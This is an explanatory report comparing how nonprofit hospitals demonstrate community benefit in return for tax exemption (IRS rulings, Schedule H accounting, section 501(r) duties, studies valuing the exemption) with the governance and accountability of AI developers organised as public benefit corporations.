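# Measuring whether an AI developer with a public mission delivers public benefit: lessons from nonprofit hospitals

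## The bargain: public privileges in return for public benefit

Some organisations hold a special position because they promise to benefit the public. A nonprofit hospital in the United States pays no income tax and is expected to benefit its community in return. Several companies that build advanced AI have written a promise to benefit humanity into their legal charters. Their regulators, employees and investors have to decide how much weight to give that promise. In both cases, people outside the organisation need a way to tell whether it delivers the benefit it promised.

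The debate over hospitals is several decades older than the one over AI developers and has produced many more rulings, tax returns, studies and lawsuits. The two cases also differ in tax treatment, which affects almost every other part of the comparison. A hospital's tax exemption costs taxpayers money, so a critic can ask whether the hospital gives back at least that much. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company that pays ordinary taxes, so anything the public has given them is something other than a tax exemption.

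### The charitable tax exemption

Section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code exempts organisations with religious, charitable, scientific, educational and similar purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) lists four federal benefits for hospitals: no income tax, no federal unemployment tax, access to tax-exempt bonds, and a tax deduction for their donors. State and local governments also give hospitals relief from income, sales and property taxes.

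In exchange, the organisation accepts limits set out in guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which administers federal taxes. Its founding documents must confine it to exempt purposes and commit its assets to charity if it dissolves. None of its net earnings may go to private shareholders or individuals. It may not campaign for or against a candidate, and it may do only limited lobbying. An official can check much of this by reading the organisation's charter and accounts.

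It is harder to check whether the organisation serves the public. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court denied the exemption to schools that discriminated against Black people. It held that an exempt institution must serve a public purpose and must not act against established public policy (Dale, 2018, *Revisiting Bob Jones University*). The Court did not specify how much public benefit the institution must provide.

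Health care is not on the statutory list of purposes, but hospitals came to count as charities because of how they once operated. Aitsebaomo (2004), in *The Nonprofit Hospital*, traces their exemption to a time when religious societies ran hospitals exclusively for the poor, with donated money, unpaid doctors, and nurses who worked for room and board. Nobody needed to measure the community benefit of such hospitals. Hospitals that charged most of their patients did need a standard, and because Congress had not written one, the IRS had to.

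### The 1956 and 1969 rulings

The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-185* (1956) is a revenue ruling, a published statement of how the agency applies the law. It set four requirements for hospitals. A hospital had to be a nonprofit formed to care for the sick. It could not reserve its facilities for a closed group of doctors, and its earnings could not go to private individuals. It also had to operate "to the extent of its financial ability for those not able to pay".

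The standard never set a numerical threshold. A hospital with a low charity record could still qualify, for instance if few people in its community needed free care. But an examiner at least knew to compare the care a hospital gave free or below cost with the hospital's means. Under the ruling, a hospital also could not turn away patients who needed care and could not pay, and it could not bill everyone in full and then count the unpaid bills as charity.

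Thirteen years later, the IRS dropped the requirement. In 1965, Congress had created Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid, the one for people on low incomes. The Congressional Research Service notes that this wider coverage substantially reduced the need for charity care. The IRS set out the new standard in *Rev. Rul. 69-545* (1969), using two unnamed hospitals as examples.

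Hospital A has 250 beds and a board of prominent local citizens. Any qualified doctor in the area can practise there. Its emergency room is open full time and turns nobody away. For other care, the hospital ordinarily admits only people who can pay, directly or through insurance or a public programme, and refers the rest to another hospital that treats the poor. It usually ends the year with a surplus, which it spends on buildings, debt, patient care, training and research. Hospital B has 60 beds. The five doctors who used to own it now sit on its board with their accountant and lawyer. In five years they have let only four other doctors practise there. The five rent themselves offices below the local rate, and the hospital has told ambulances to take emergencies elsewhere.

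The IRS held that Hospital A qualifies but Hospital B does not, because Hospital B is under private control. Hospital A would probably have failed in 1956, because it sends poor patients away. In 1969, however, the IRS reasoned that promoting health is itself a charitable purpose, provided the group that benefits is broad enough, even if that group excludes people who cannot pay.

The IRS now draws six factors from this pair of examples as evidence of *community benefit*, the services to the public that justify a hospital's exemption. The factors are an emergency room open to all, a board drawn from the community, an open medical staff, care for everyone able to pay (including through Medicare and Medicaid), surplus spent on facilities and patient care, and surplus spent on training, education and research. Free care for the poor is still significant evidence, but the IRS does not require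 it. No single factor is decisive. In 1983 the IRS considered a hospital that matched Hospital A but had no emergency room, because a state planning agency had found that one would duplicate services nearby. The IRS decided that the lack of an emergency room did not by itself disqualify the hospital.

This flexibility is defensible, because a cancer hospital has little use for an emergency room and a town where nearly everyone has insurance needs less free care. But it made measurement much harder, and the vagueness of the standard is only part of the reason. Several of the factors describe how a hospital runs rather than what anybody receives. A board of local citizens may well steer a hospital toward local needs, for example, but counting the citizens does not show that it did. Other factors describe things a sensible business would do anyway, since for-profit hospitals also treat patients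 who can pay and spend money on their buildings. A hospital could score well on those factors and still provide no *incremental benefit*, which is benefit beyond what a comparable hospital without the exemption would provide. The factors also carry no weights, so two examiners could disagree about the same hospital without either making a mistake.

In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, said that the community benefit factors are not requirements and that the IRS has no authority to tell hospitals what they must do. It asked Congress to write more specific language into the tax code. In 2023 GAO reported that the law still did not define community benefit. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), found that the vague definition makes it difficult for hospitals and the IRS to determine whether the benefits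 justify the exemption. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added firmer duties, such as a written financial assistance policy and limits on aggressive debt collection. Hospitals now also itemise their spending on a federal form, Schedule H, but no federal rule specifies how much spending is enough.

The people with the most at stake could not contest the change in court. Several low-income people, and groups representing them, sued the Treasury over the 1969 ruling, but in *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that it was "purely speculative" whether any hospital had refused them care because of the ruling, or whether a win in court would get anyone treated. The plaintiffs lacked evidence that the tax rule changed what hospitals did. A regulator would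 need the same evidence to work out how much public benefit the exemption produces.

### The public benefit corporation

AI developers make their promise through a different legal form, the *public benefit corporation* (PBC), which has stockholders and exists partly to make money for them. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must also name at least one specific public benefit. The definition of a benefit is very broad, covering any "positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on some category of people, communities or interests, other than stockholders in their role as stockholders.

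The directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each. At least every two years, the company must report to its stockholders on how it has promoted the benefit.

The balancing duty matters most when a company is up for sale. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public square, they would have had to accept his 2022 offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Directors of a PBC could have weighed the other considerations.

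A Delaware court has now confirmed this. In 2025 MPower Financing, a student lender with PBC status, ran short of cash and took money from two existing lenders on terms that let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had a duty to seek the best price, as directors of an ordinary corporation do when control changes hands. In July 2026 the Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such duty and dismissed the case (Greco and Guarnera 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). The statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

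That standard is easy for directors to meet. The stockholders challenged only the search for a better price, so the judge did not need to describe what a bad balance between profit and public benefit would look like.

It is not obvious who would bring that question to court. A PBC's directors owe no legal duty to the people its stated benefit is supposed to reach. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq in November 2026, and *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) put its value at listing at $1.5 trillion. Two per cent of that is $30 billion, while $2 million is about 22,500 shares at the 20 November closing price of $88.91 given in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The listing therefore allowed many more people to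 sue, but all of them are investors, and the investors in the MPower case were complaining about money. The general public is in roughly the same position as the Eastern Kentucky plaintiffs in 1976, who had no standing to sue.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. On 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it reorganised. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives both the same mission, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence is, loosely, AI that can do most of the work people can.)

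The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. At the reorganisation it held 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. A special Class N share would preserve the Foundation's power over the board even if it sold all its stock, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The campaign group Not For Private Gain says that safety and security decisions need the Foundation's approval, and that the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

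That is strong control on paper, but its weak point is that the two boards have nearly the same members. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published a year after the reorganisation, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The IRS treats control of a hospital's board by its own staff as a sign that the hospital may serve private interests. The parallel is loose, because OpenAI described all but one of its directors in 2025 as independent. Still, the same people have to put the mission first as Foundation directors and weigh it against investors' returns as company directors.

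Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit above it. Its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The wording has changed once. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the 2021 version, which had "cultural, social and technological improvement" instead of "long-term benefit".

Anthropic decided early that PBC status was too weak on its own. It explained in 2023 that the form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to weigh it. It therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in the company who hold Class T stock, which carries the power to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, describes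 it as a "purpose trust", which serves a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. The trustees choose their own successors "in a manner akin to the directors of a hospital", after consulting the company. The company and some groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the paper mentions no such right for the public.

How much control the Trust has had since the listing is debatable. Under the arrangements Ortutay describes, the Trust elects three of seven directors on its own. The other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold a 50.1% majority of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.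 Gadinis argues that trustees who dislike a decision can respond only by removing directors, which is burdensome, and that they may not be able to remove a majority.

Google DeepMind's mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but it has no special legal form to support that mission, and its parent, Alphabet, is a conventional for-profit corporation. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that their structural differences matter little because all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. If this is right, the legal commitments at OpenAI and Anthropic produce no incremental benefit. Google DeepMind is useful for testing the claim because it is the closest available match to those two companies without a binding mission.

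The three missions are nearly interchangeable. None specifies a quantity, a date, or any group smaller than humanity. Anthropic's current wording is probably the hardest to check, since nobody can observe a long-term benefit until much later.

### What the public gave

A company with stockholders cannot be a 501(c)(3) charity, because a charity may not pass its earnings to private shareholders. The comparison between such companies and nonprofit hospitals therefore does not extend to the tax exemption. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception because it is the original nonprofit, which applied for charitable status in 2016. The older bargain, tax exemption in return for public benefit, still applies to the Foundation but not to the company it controls.

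The law lets a PBC's directors turn down money for the sake of the mission with little fear of losing a lawsuit. Stockholders bear the cost, which they knew about when they bought their shares, so the public pays nothing that would show up in a budget.

The public may be contributing to the bargain in another way, by bearing risk. Anthropic's case for the Trust rests on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. The company thinks AI could bring the general public national security risks, economic disruption and even "fundamental threats to humanity", as well as enormous gains in health and safety. Yet the public cannot negotiate with an AI developer as a customer can. An analyst can ask whether a hospital's community benefit exceeds the tax it did not pay, but no one has a figure for the public's exposure to risk from AI, so the same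 comparison is not possible for an AI developer. The remaining question is what the company does that a similar company without the mission would not.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Claims of benefit can be about what an organisation spends (its *inputs*), what it produces with the money (its *outputs*), or what changes in people's lives as a result (its *outcomes*).

A hospital's spending on *charity care* (free or discounted treatment for patients who qualify under its financial assistance policy) is an input. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that nonprofit hospitals spent $15.7 billion on it in 2021. The operations and clinic visits that the money pays for are outputs. The outcome is whether those patients end up healthier, or with less debt, than they otherwise would have. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) contains a similar chain for an AI developer.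 In it, Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the OpenAI Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protection against the risks of AI. That money is an input, though so far it has only been promised. Open health datasets would be an output, and faster diagnoses and cures that reach patients would be outcomes.

Inputs are the easiest to count and the least informative. A hospital's charity spending can rise because its costs rose, and a dataset can go unused. Organizations promise outcomes in their missions, but outcomes have many causes. A patient's health also depends on income and housing, and a new drug depends on the work of many laboratories. AI developers also promise to prevent certain harms, and a catastrophe that was prevented can't be counted, a problem that hospitals mostly do not have. Delaware's definition of a public benefit allows for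 this kind of promise because it includes reducing harm.

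## How hospitals count and report community benefit

A nonprofit hospital reports its community benefit once a year on Schedule H, an attachment to the public tax return (Form 990) that exempt organisations file. Part I totals the community benefit in dollars and as a share of the hospital's expenses. Parts II and III list spending and losses that the IRS excludes from that total. The remaining parts cover joint ventures, each hospital's policies on billing and financial assistance, and written explanations. Much of the public argument about hospitals is over which spending and losses should count toward the Part I total.

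### What goes into the total

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule H (Form 990)* define the categories that make up the total.

| Category | What the hospital counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Charity care | Free or discounted care under its financial assistance policy | Unpaid bills, prompt-payment discounts, insurers' negotiated discounts |
| Medicaid shortfall | The cost of treating patients in Medicaid and similar programmes for people on low incomes, minus what the programmes pay | Medicare |
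| Health professions education | Training for residents, students and outside professionals | Courses open only to its own staff |
| Research | Studies whose results it makes public | Studies that companies pay for |
| Subsidised health services | Needed clinical services that lose money, such as neonatal intensive care | Losses from charity care, Medicaid and unpaid bills |
| Community health improvement | Programmes to improve local health, plus the cost of planning them | Marketing, and programmes for employees only |
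| Cash and in-kind donations | Gifts to other groups, restricted in writing to one of the purposes above | Unrestricted gifts, and volunteering in employees' own time |

In each category, the hospital adds up its direct costs and a share of its overheads, then subtracts any revenue the activity brought in, including grants earmarked for it. The hospital would subtract a $1 million gift restricted to free care, but if it chose to spend an unrestricted gift of the same size on free care, it would subtract nothing and count the full amount as community benefit. If revenue exceeds costs in a category, the hospital enters zero as the net amount, so a profit on Medicaid, for example, never appears as a negative number.

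Several rules are meant to separate help for the community from ordinary business. A hospital can count the cost of educating nurses who are free to work anywhere, but not nurses who must then work for the hospital. It can't count a free screening event if the main purpose is to bring in insured patients.

The test for subsidised services comes closest to measuring incremental benefit. The hospital has to show that the service loses money even after removing the losses that belong elsewhere on the form. It must also be reasonable to conclude that, if the hospital closed the service, the community would lose it or have too little of it, or the government or another charity would have to take it over. This is the right comparison, between the world with the hospital's service and the world without it. But the hospital judges for itself whether the service passes, and it keeps the supporting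 worksheets in its own files instead of sending them to the IRS.

### Turning list prices into costs

Hospitals have list prices, called gross charges, which are usually well above what the care costs them. A hospital that measured charity care in list prices would exaggerate what it gave up, and could look more generous by raising its prices. The IRS requires hospitals to report the cost of the care instead.

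Many hospitals estimate that cost with a *cost-to-charge ratio*. The hospital starts with its operating expenses and removes bad debt, activities other than patient care, certain state taxes, and community benefit spending that it calculates separately. It then divides the remaining cost by its gross charges for patient care. Suppose a hospital spends $300 million on patient care for which its list prices come to $900 million, which gives a ratio of one third. If it forgave $30 million of charges under its financial assistance policy, the calculation is:

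$30 million × ($300 million ÷ $900 million) = $10 million of charity care

If the hospital doubled all its list prices, the forgone charges would rise to $60 million, but its cost-to-charge ratio would fall to one sixth, so the estimated cost of the care would still be $10 million.

A single cost-to-charge ratio assumes the same markup on every service. In *Community Benefit Under Heightened Scrutiny*, a set of training slides for hospitals from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, Todd and Gluth (2026) warn that this understates the cost of emergency and intensive care. If the true ratio in the emergency department were one half, $30 million of forgone charges there would represent care that cost $15 million. The IRS tells each hospital to use the most accurate method it has, which may be a ratio or a detailed cost accounting system, so two hospitals could follow the instructions and report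 different amounts for the same care.

Many states tax hospitals, use the money to draw federal Medicaid funds, and pay much of it back to the hospitals. A hospital counts the tax as a cost and the payments as revenue. If the state has not made clear whether the payments are mainly for charity care or for Medicaid, the hospital may use a reasonable estimate to split the tax and the payments between its charity care and Medicaid lines. The split doesn't change the two lines' total, but it changes the charity care figure, which critics quote most often.

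### The argument over Medicare, Medicaid and bad debt

Part II covers *community building*, which is work outside medicine such as housing, job creation and environmental improvements. The hospital has to explain how the work promotes health. If a project also meets the definition of community health improvement, the hospital may report it in Part I instead, and Todd and Gluth advise hospitals to look for projects they could move. Hospitals spend little on community building, about 0.1% of expenses or less for every type of hospital in figures from the American Hospital Association (AHA), the industry's main trade group.

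Medicare shortfall is much larger. The IRS's draft *2008 Schedule H (Form 990) Instructions* (2008) already placed most Medicare figures in Part III, outside the community benefit total, but a hospital may still argue in writing that some or all of the loss is a community benefit. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Statement of Record for House Ways and Means Oversight Hearing* (2025) puts the shortfall at 3.8% of expenses at large hospitals. Their Part I benefits equal 11.9% of expenses, so adding the shortfall would raise their total by about a third. At children's hospitals, the shortfall is 0.2% of expenses.

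The American Hospital Association (AHA) argues that Medicare shortfalls should count as community benefit because they are real losses. On this view, a hospital that treats older people for less than their care costs is paying for their access to it, and can't spend that money on anything else. The AHA also argues that needs vary from place to place, so a narrow measure would miss much of what hospitals do. In its words, "every dollar spent — or lost — in service to the community deserves recognition". The 1969 ruling gives some support to counting the shortfalls, because it treats care for Medicare patients as a sign of community benefit.

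Critics count fewer kinds of spending as community benefit. The Lown Institute's *Hospital Fair Share Spending, 2026* (2026) compares what hospitals spend on their communities with the value of their tax exemptions. Hospital groups complain that its method omits Medicare and Medicaid shortfalls, according to The Madison Focal's *Most Wisconsin nonprofit hospitals get more in tax breaks* (2026).

There are good reasons not to count Medicare shortfalls as community benefit. Medicare covers older people at every income, so accepting it does not in itself help the poor. For-profit hospitals accept it too, without a tax exemption. The size of the shortfall also depends on the hospital's costs, so a wasteful hospital would get more credit than an efficient one for treating the same patients. The accounting firm EY (2025) found that 73.6% of hospitals and systems reported a Medicare shortfall in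 their 2022 filings. The other quarter or so did not, which suggests that Medicare's rates don't make a loss inevitable.

The AHA partly answers the point about for-profit hospitals by citing research that nonprofit hospitals are considerably more likely to offer unprofitable services, such as psychiatric and hospice care. But hospitals already get credit for many of these losses in Part I. When a hospital calculates its losses on subsidised services, it leaves out losses on Medicaid, charity care and bad debt but includes losses on Medicare. It can therefore count a trauma unit's Medicare losses if the community needs the unit. The IRS excludes the Medicare shortfall on other services, where the claim to incremental benefit is weakest.

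The Part III figure is incomplete even as a measure of Medicare losses. It covers only the costs that hospitals list in the report they file with Medicare, and omits private Medicare plans and doctors' services that the hospital bills for. Hospitals can add those figures in the written section, but readers can't easily combine them across thousands of returns.

Some of the same objections apply to Medicaid, which the IRS does count. For-profit hospitals also treat Medicaid patients, and a hospital with high costs also reports a larger Medicaid shortfall. The case for counting Medicaid is stronger because its patients have low incomes and a hospital could avoid them through its choice of location and services. In *AHA's Statement to House Ways and Means on Nonprofit Reporting Draft Bill* (2026), the American Hospital Association, a trade group, objected to new reporting rules that focused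 on financial assistance and left out Medicaid shortfall. The objection is fair if the aim is to measure care for poor people, many of whom have Medicaid and never need charity care. Measuring incremental benefit would require knowing how much more Medicaid care the hospital provides than a similar for-profit hospital would, and Schedule H does not include that comparison.

The last disputed item is *bad debt*, the bills that patients were expected to pay and didn't. All businesses have some, and it did not count as charity even under the 1956 ruling. The distinction also matters to patients, who may face debt collectors over bad debt but not over charity care. It is harder to draw for patients who would have qualified for charity care but never completed an application. The AHA describes these patients as falling through the cracks of coverage and eligibility systems, and wants hospitals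 to get credit for their unpaid bills. The IRS lets hospitals estimate this part of their bad debt in Part III by any reasonable method, but not add it to their community benefit total. Only 38.5% of the hospitals and systems in EY's summary reported such an estimate, and it averaged 0.2% of expenses.

That average probably understates how much the classification matters. Todd and Gluth examined returns from 57 Missouri hospitals and found that at the median hospital in the smallest size group, charity care equaled only 36% of bad debt. They recommend *presumptive eligibility*, in which a hospital uses information it already has or buys to decide that a patient qualifies for charity care, without requiring an application. A hospital that does this before sending a bill spares the patient the debt. If it waits until collection has failed, its charity care figure still rises, but the patient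 benefits much less.

### The duties added in 2010

The Affordable Care Act added section 501(r) to the tax code but did not settle any of these arguments about counting. The section sets four duties that each hospital must meet separately, even when it belongs to a larger system. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9504, the "Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act"* (2026) explains these duties in detail.

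The hospital must carry out a *community health needs assessment* at least once every three years. It gathers views from people who represent the community, including public health experts, and publishes the results. It must then adopt a plan to meet the needs it found. If it leaves any of them unaddressed, it must explain why on its tax return. A hospital that fails to do the assessment or adopt the plan owes a tax of $50,000 for each year of failure, and a hospital system owes that amount for each hospital that fails.

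The hospital must also have a written financial assistance policy that states who qualifies, what help they get and how to apply. It must have a policy of treating emergencies whether or not the patient qualifies for assistance. Under the third duty, the hospital cannot bill a patient who qualifies more for emergency or medically necessary care than it generally bills for insured patients. If a scan has a list price of $3,000 but the hospital generally bills $1,000 for insured patients, it can bill a patient who qualifies at most $1,000.

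The fourth duty limits debt collection. Before a hospital sues a patient, garnishes wages, reports the debt to a credit bureau or takes similar steps, it must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the patient qualifies for help. It can do this by telling the patient about the policy and waiting at least 120 days after the first bill following discharge, or by using presumptive eligibility.

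There is no fixed fine for breaking the rules on financial assistance, charges or collection, but the IRS can revoke the organisation's tax exemption for breaking any of them. If the organisation has several hospitals, the IRS can instead tax the income of the one that broke the rule, according to the IRS's *Section 4959 Excise Tax for Failure to Meet the Requirements*. The IRS can also impose either sanction for a failure to assess health needs, on top of the $50,000 excise tax. It can't use the alternative to revocation if the organisation has only one hospital, so a small independent hospital formally risks more than a large system does for the same failure. If the hospital loses its exemption, its bonds could also lose their tax-exempt status, according to the IRS's *Consequence of non-compliance with Section 501(r)*.

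The IRS does not penalise minor, inadvertent errors that a hospital promptly corrects. It also excuses more serious failures if they were neither wilful nor egregious and the hospital corrects and discloses them, although the $50,000 tax can still apply. However, EY (2025) describes a case in which the IRS revoked the tax-exempt status of a hospital that had adopted no plan and whose assessment report did not clearly identify which hospital it covered.

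These duties, especially the limits on charges and collection, protect patients in ways that a spending total can't. But the hospital decides who qualifies for assistance, and most of the protections depend on that decision. A hospital with a strict policy can therefore comply with section 501(r) while helping few people. Of the 57 Missouri hospitals, 39 gave free care to people with incomes up to twice the federal poverty level. Eight set the limit at the poverty level, and one set it at four times that level.

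### How far the filings can be compared

Because of these policy differences, the same patient's unpaid bill could count as charity care at one hospital and bad debt at another. Differences in charity care totals therefore reflect local poverty and how well each hospital screens its patients, as well as generosity.

Researchers can check the charity care reported on a hospital's tax return against its filing with the federal agency that runs Medicare, which uses a slightly different definition. Zare and Anderson, in *Beyond the Bottom Line*, report no systematic difference between the two sources in the amounts of charity care, and mostly minor differences for individual hospitals. This is reassuring about gross errors, but both figures come from the same hospital's accounts, so a mistake in the underlying records could easily appear in both.

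Accountants' advice to hospitals suggests that reported community benefit can be too low or too high. An accounting primer from CHA, a Catholic hospital association, and Vizient, a health care company, covers causes of both errors. Todd and Gluth go through the form line by line and find that hospitals often forget to count state Medicaid taxes, the time staff spend supervising students, and the overheads of small programmes. Hospitals also over-report, for example by valuing donated goods at market price instead of cost, or by failing to subtract earmarked grants. Todd and Gluth work for a firm that sells tax advice to hospitals, so their emphasis on under-reporting is unsurprising, but their examples are specific and follow from the IRS's rules.

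Some of the corrections would change the reported total without changing anything the hospital does. A donation to a local clinic counts only if the hospital restricts it in writing to an approved purpose. A programme that the hospital left out for lack of a documented need can qualify once someone documents the need. When a hospital's reported benefit rises, a reader of the return therefore can't tell how much of the increase comes from better bookkeeping.

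Schedule H can also hide differences between hospitals in the same system. An organisation that runs several hospitals combines their spending on one Schedule H, and related organisations can also file a group return. Part V lists the hospitals and their policies, but the community benefit figures in Part I are for the whole organisation. Suppose a system has two hospitals with equal budgets. The hospital in a rich suburb spends 1% of its budget on charity care, and the one in a poor district spends 5%. The return shows only the combined figure of 3%, so the suburb's residents cannot use it to find out how much their own hospital spends.

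According to the Congressional Research Service, the GAO recommended that the IRS consider the benefits and costs of hospital-by-hospital reporting, and the IRS decided against it. Congress is now considering a bill, H.R. 9504, that would require such reporting for most organisations with more than 100 staffed beds or more than $100 million in patient revenue. All nonprofit hospitals would also have to report how many applications for financial assistance they received, granted and denied. Those counts would help distinguish a hospital that has few poor patients from one that denies them assistance, though they would miss people who never apply. The House Ways and Means Committee voted 25 to 15 in favour of the bill on 1 July (*Votes of the Committee*, 2026). The AHA says that dividing a system's shared overheads among its hospitals would be costly and difficult. That is a problem for administrative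 costs, but much less of one for charity care, which begins with a patient's bill at a particular hospital.

### What the form leaves out

Even with better accounting, Schedule H would mostly record inputs. Hospitals must report what they spent in each category, but the columns for the number of programmes and people served are optional. The "persons served" column counts contacts with patients, so one person who visits a clinic ten times can count as ten. None of the columns shows whether a patient recovered, avoided debt or lived longer.

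The needs assessment is more directly about health, because it starts with local problems such as diabetes or addiction, but the hospital only has to describe what it is doing about them. H.R. 9504 would also require large hospital organisations to report their spending on their three highest-priority needs and describe the effect on community health. That description could be useful, but it won't show that the hospital caused any improvement unless it includes a baseline and a comparison group.

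Hospitals make claims about outcomes elsewhere. In its 2025 statement, the AHA credits an Indiana programme with cutting readmissions by 64% and emergency visits by 24%. Trained volunteers from local congregations support patients after they leave hospital. The statement mentions no comparison group. The programme serves isolated patients and heavy users of care, and people who have recently needed a lot of care often need less later, even without help. If the programme qualified as community health improvement, Schedule H would show its cost, which would be the same whether or not the programme had kept anyone out of hospital.

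## Studies that weigh the tax exemption against the benefit

Hospitals report their community benefit on Schedule H, but not the value of the taxes they avoided. The government keeps no official tally of that value, according to *The Federal Tax Benefits for Nonprofit Hospitals*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal policy group. Researchers have to estimate it before they can compare it with the benefit, and their results differ widely. In a study for the American Hospital Association, EY found that benefits exceeded exemptions by more than $94 billion in 2022. The Lown Institute, a think tank, found that just over half of nonprofit hospitals received more in tax breaks in 2023 than they gave back.

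### Valuing the exemption, tax by tax

Exempt hospitals are not billed for the taxes they would otherwise owe, so researchers have to estimate the amount. *Estimation of Tax Benefit of US Nonprofit Hospitals* (Plummer, Socal and Bai, 2024), published in *JAMA*, estimates a total of $37.4 billion in 2021 for 2,927 hospitals, using the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare. The parts shown in the table add up to slightly more because of rounding. The methods are the usual ones in this research, which the Lown Institute (2025) compared in an appendix to one of its reports.

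| Exemption | How researchers usually estimate it | Value in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal income tax | 21% of the hospital's profit, after deductions | $11.5 billion |
| Sales tax | State and local rates, applied to spending on supplies | $9.1 billion |
| Property tax | Local rates, applied to land, buildings and equipment | $7.8 billion |
| State income tax | The state's rate, applied to profit after deductions | $3.7 billion |
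| Donations | The gifts a taxed hospital would lose, or the tax its donors save | $3.2 billion |
| Tax-exempt bonds | The interest saved on the hospital's debt | $2.1 billion |
| Federal unemployment tax | 0.6% of each employee's first $7,000 of pay, or $42 | $0.2 billion |

Plummer and colleagues found that 212 hospitals, 7% of the total, accounted for half the value of the tax exemption. That works out at an average of about $88 million each, compared with about $7 million for the others. The value per hospital bed ranged from about $25,000 in Delaware to $159,000 in Massachusetts.

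The income tax estimate depends heavily on what the hospital could deduct. Researchers typically start with its reported profit and subtract the state and local taxes it would have owed, along with some of its losses from earlier years. They also have to decide whether hospitals in the same system would file together. EY gives the example of two hospitals, one with a $10 million profit and the other with a $10 million loss. The profitable hospital would owe $2.1 million in federal tax if they filed separately, but they would owe nothing if they filed together.

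Profits also vary from year to year. In the 20 states covered by the Lown Institute's 2025 report, profits at the hospitals that made money totaled $48 billion in 2020, $80 billion in 2021 and $33 billion in 2022. Spending on the community varied much less, from $21.5 billion to $24.2 billion a year. The *JAMA* total therefore comes from an unusually profitable year, when a hospital can fall short without having cut its community spending. Averaging several years, as Lown did in that report, reduces this problem.

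The property tax exemption is hard to value because assessors have little reason to value land that pays no tax. In Wisconsin, Illinois and Michigan they do not regularly assess exempt parcels, so Lown had to estimate most of the values there. Other researchers use the property's value in the hospital's accounts, or the property tax that for-profit hospitals in the same state pay relative to their size. The results can differ a lot. Plummer and Bai (2023), in *Nonprofit hospitals' property tax benefits*, studied Indiana and concluded that, if statewide estimates were too low by the margin they had found, the savings in 2020 would be closer to $128 million. Lown's figure for Indiana is $223 million a year.

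Researchers disagree about whether to include donations when valuing the tax exemption. EY leaves them out because the tax deduction goes to the donor, who might otherwise have given the money to another charity. Plummer and colleagues count the gifts themselves, assuming that a taxed hospital would receive none. Lown counts the tax that donors save, at an assumed rate of 23%. The choice makes little difference for most hospitals, but Lown attributes $294 million of Massachusetts General Hospital's $415 million annual exemption to donations, so EY's approach would reduce the total by about 70%.

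Hospitals save on bonds because investors accept a lower rate when the interest is tax-free. Suppose an ordinary corporate bond pays 5% and investors face a 30% tax rate. A tax-exempt bond that pays 3.5% leaves them equally well off, and a hospital with $400 million of such debt saves $6 million a year. EY uses the 30% rate but thinks the true average is probably much lower, which would make the savings smaller. However, the Congressional Research Service cites an academic estimate of $9.4 billion for 2022, more than four times the *JAMA* figure for the year before. That estimate includes the profit hospitals make when they borrow at tax-exempt rates and keep their own money in investments that earn more.

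All of these estimates assume that hospitals would behave the same way if they had to pay tax. But they would look for deductions and credits, and some religious or teaching hospitals might keep an exemption on other grounds. EY calls its figures an upper bound for these reasons. The same reasons apply to the critics' estimates, although Lown points out that shareholders would also press a for-profit hospital to earn more.

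### The hospital association's ledger

For the American Hospital Association's *Estimates of the value of federal tax exemptions and community benefits* (2025), EY took the Medicare cost reports of 2,415 hospitals and scaled the results up to the whole nonprofit field. It valued the federal exemptions at $13.2 billion and the state and local exemptions, which its earlier studies had not included, at $41.1 billion. The total is $54.4 billion (figures are rounded).

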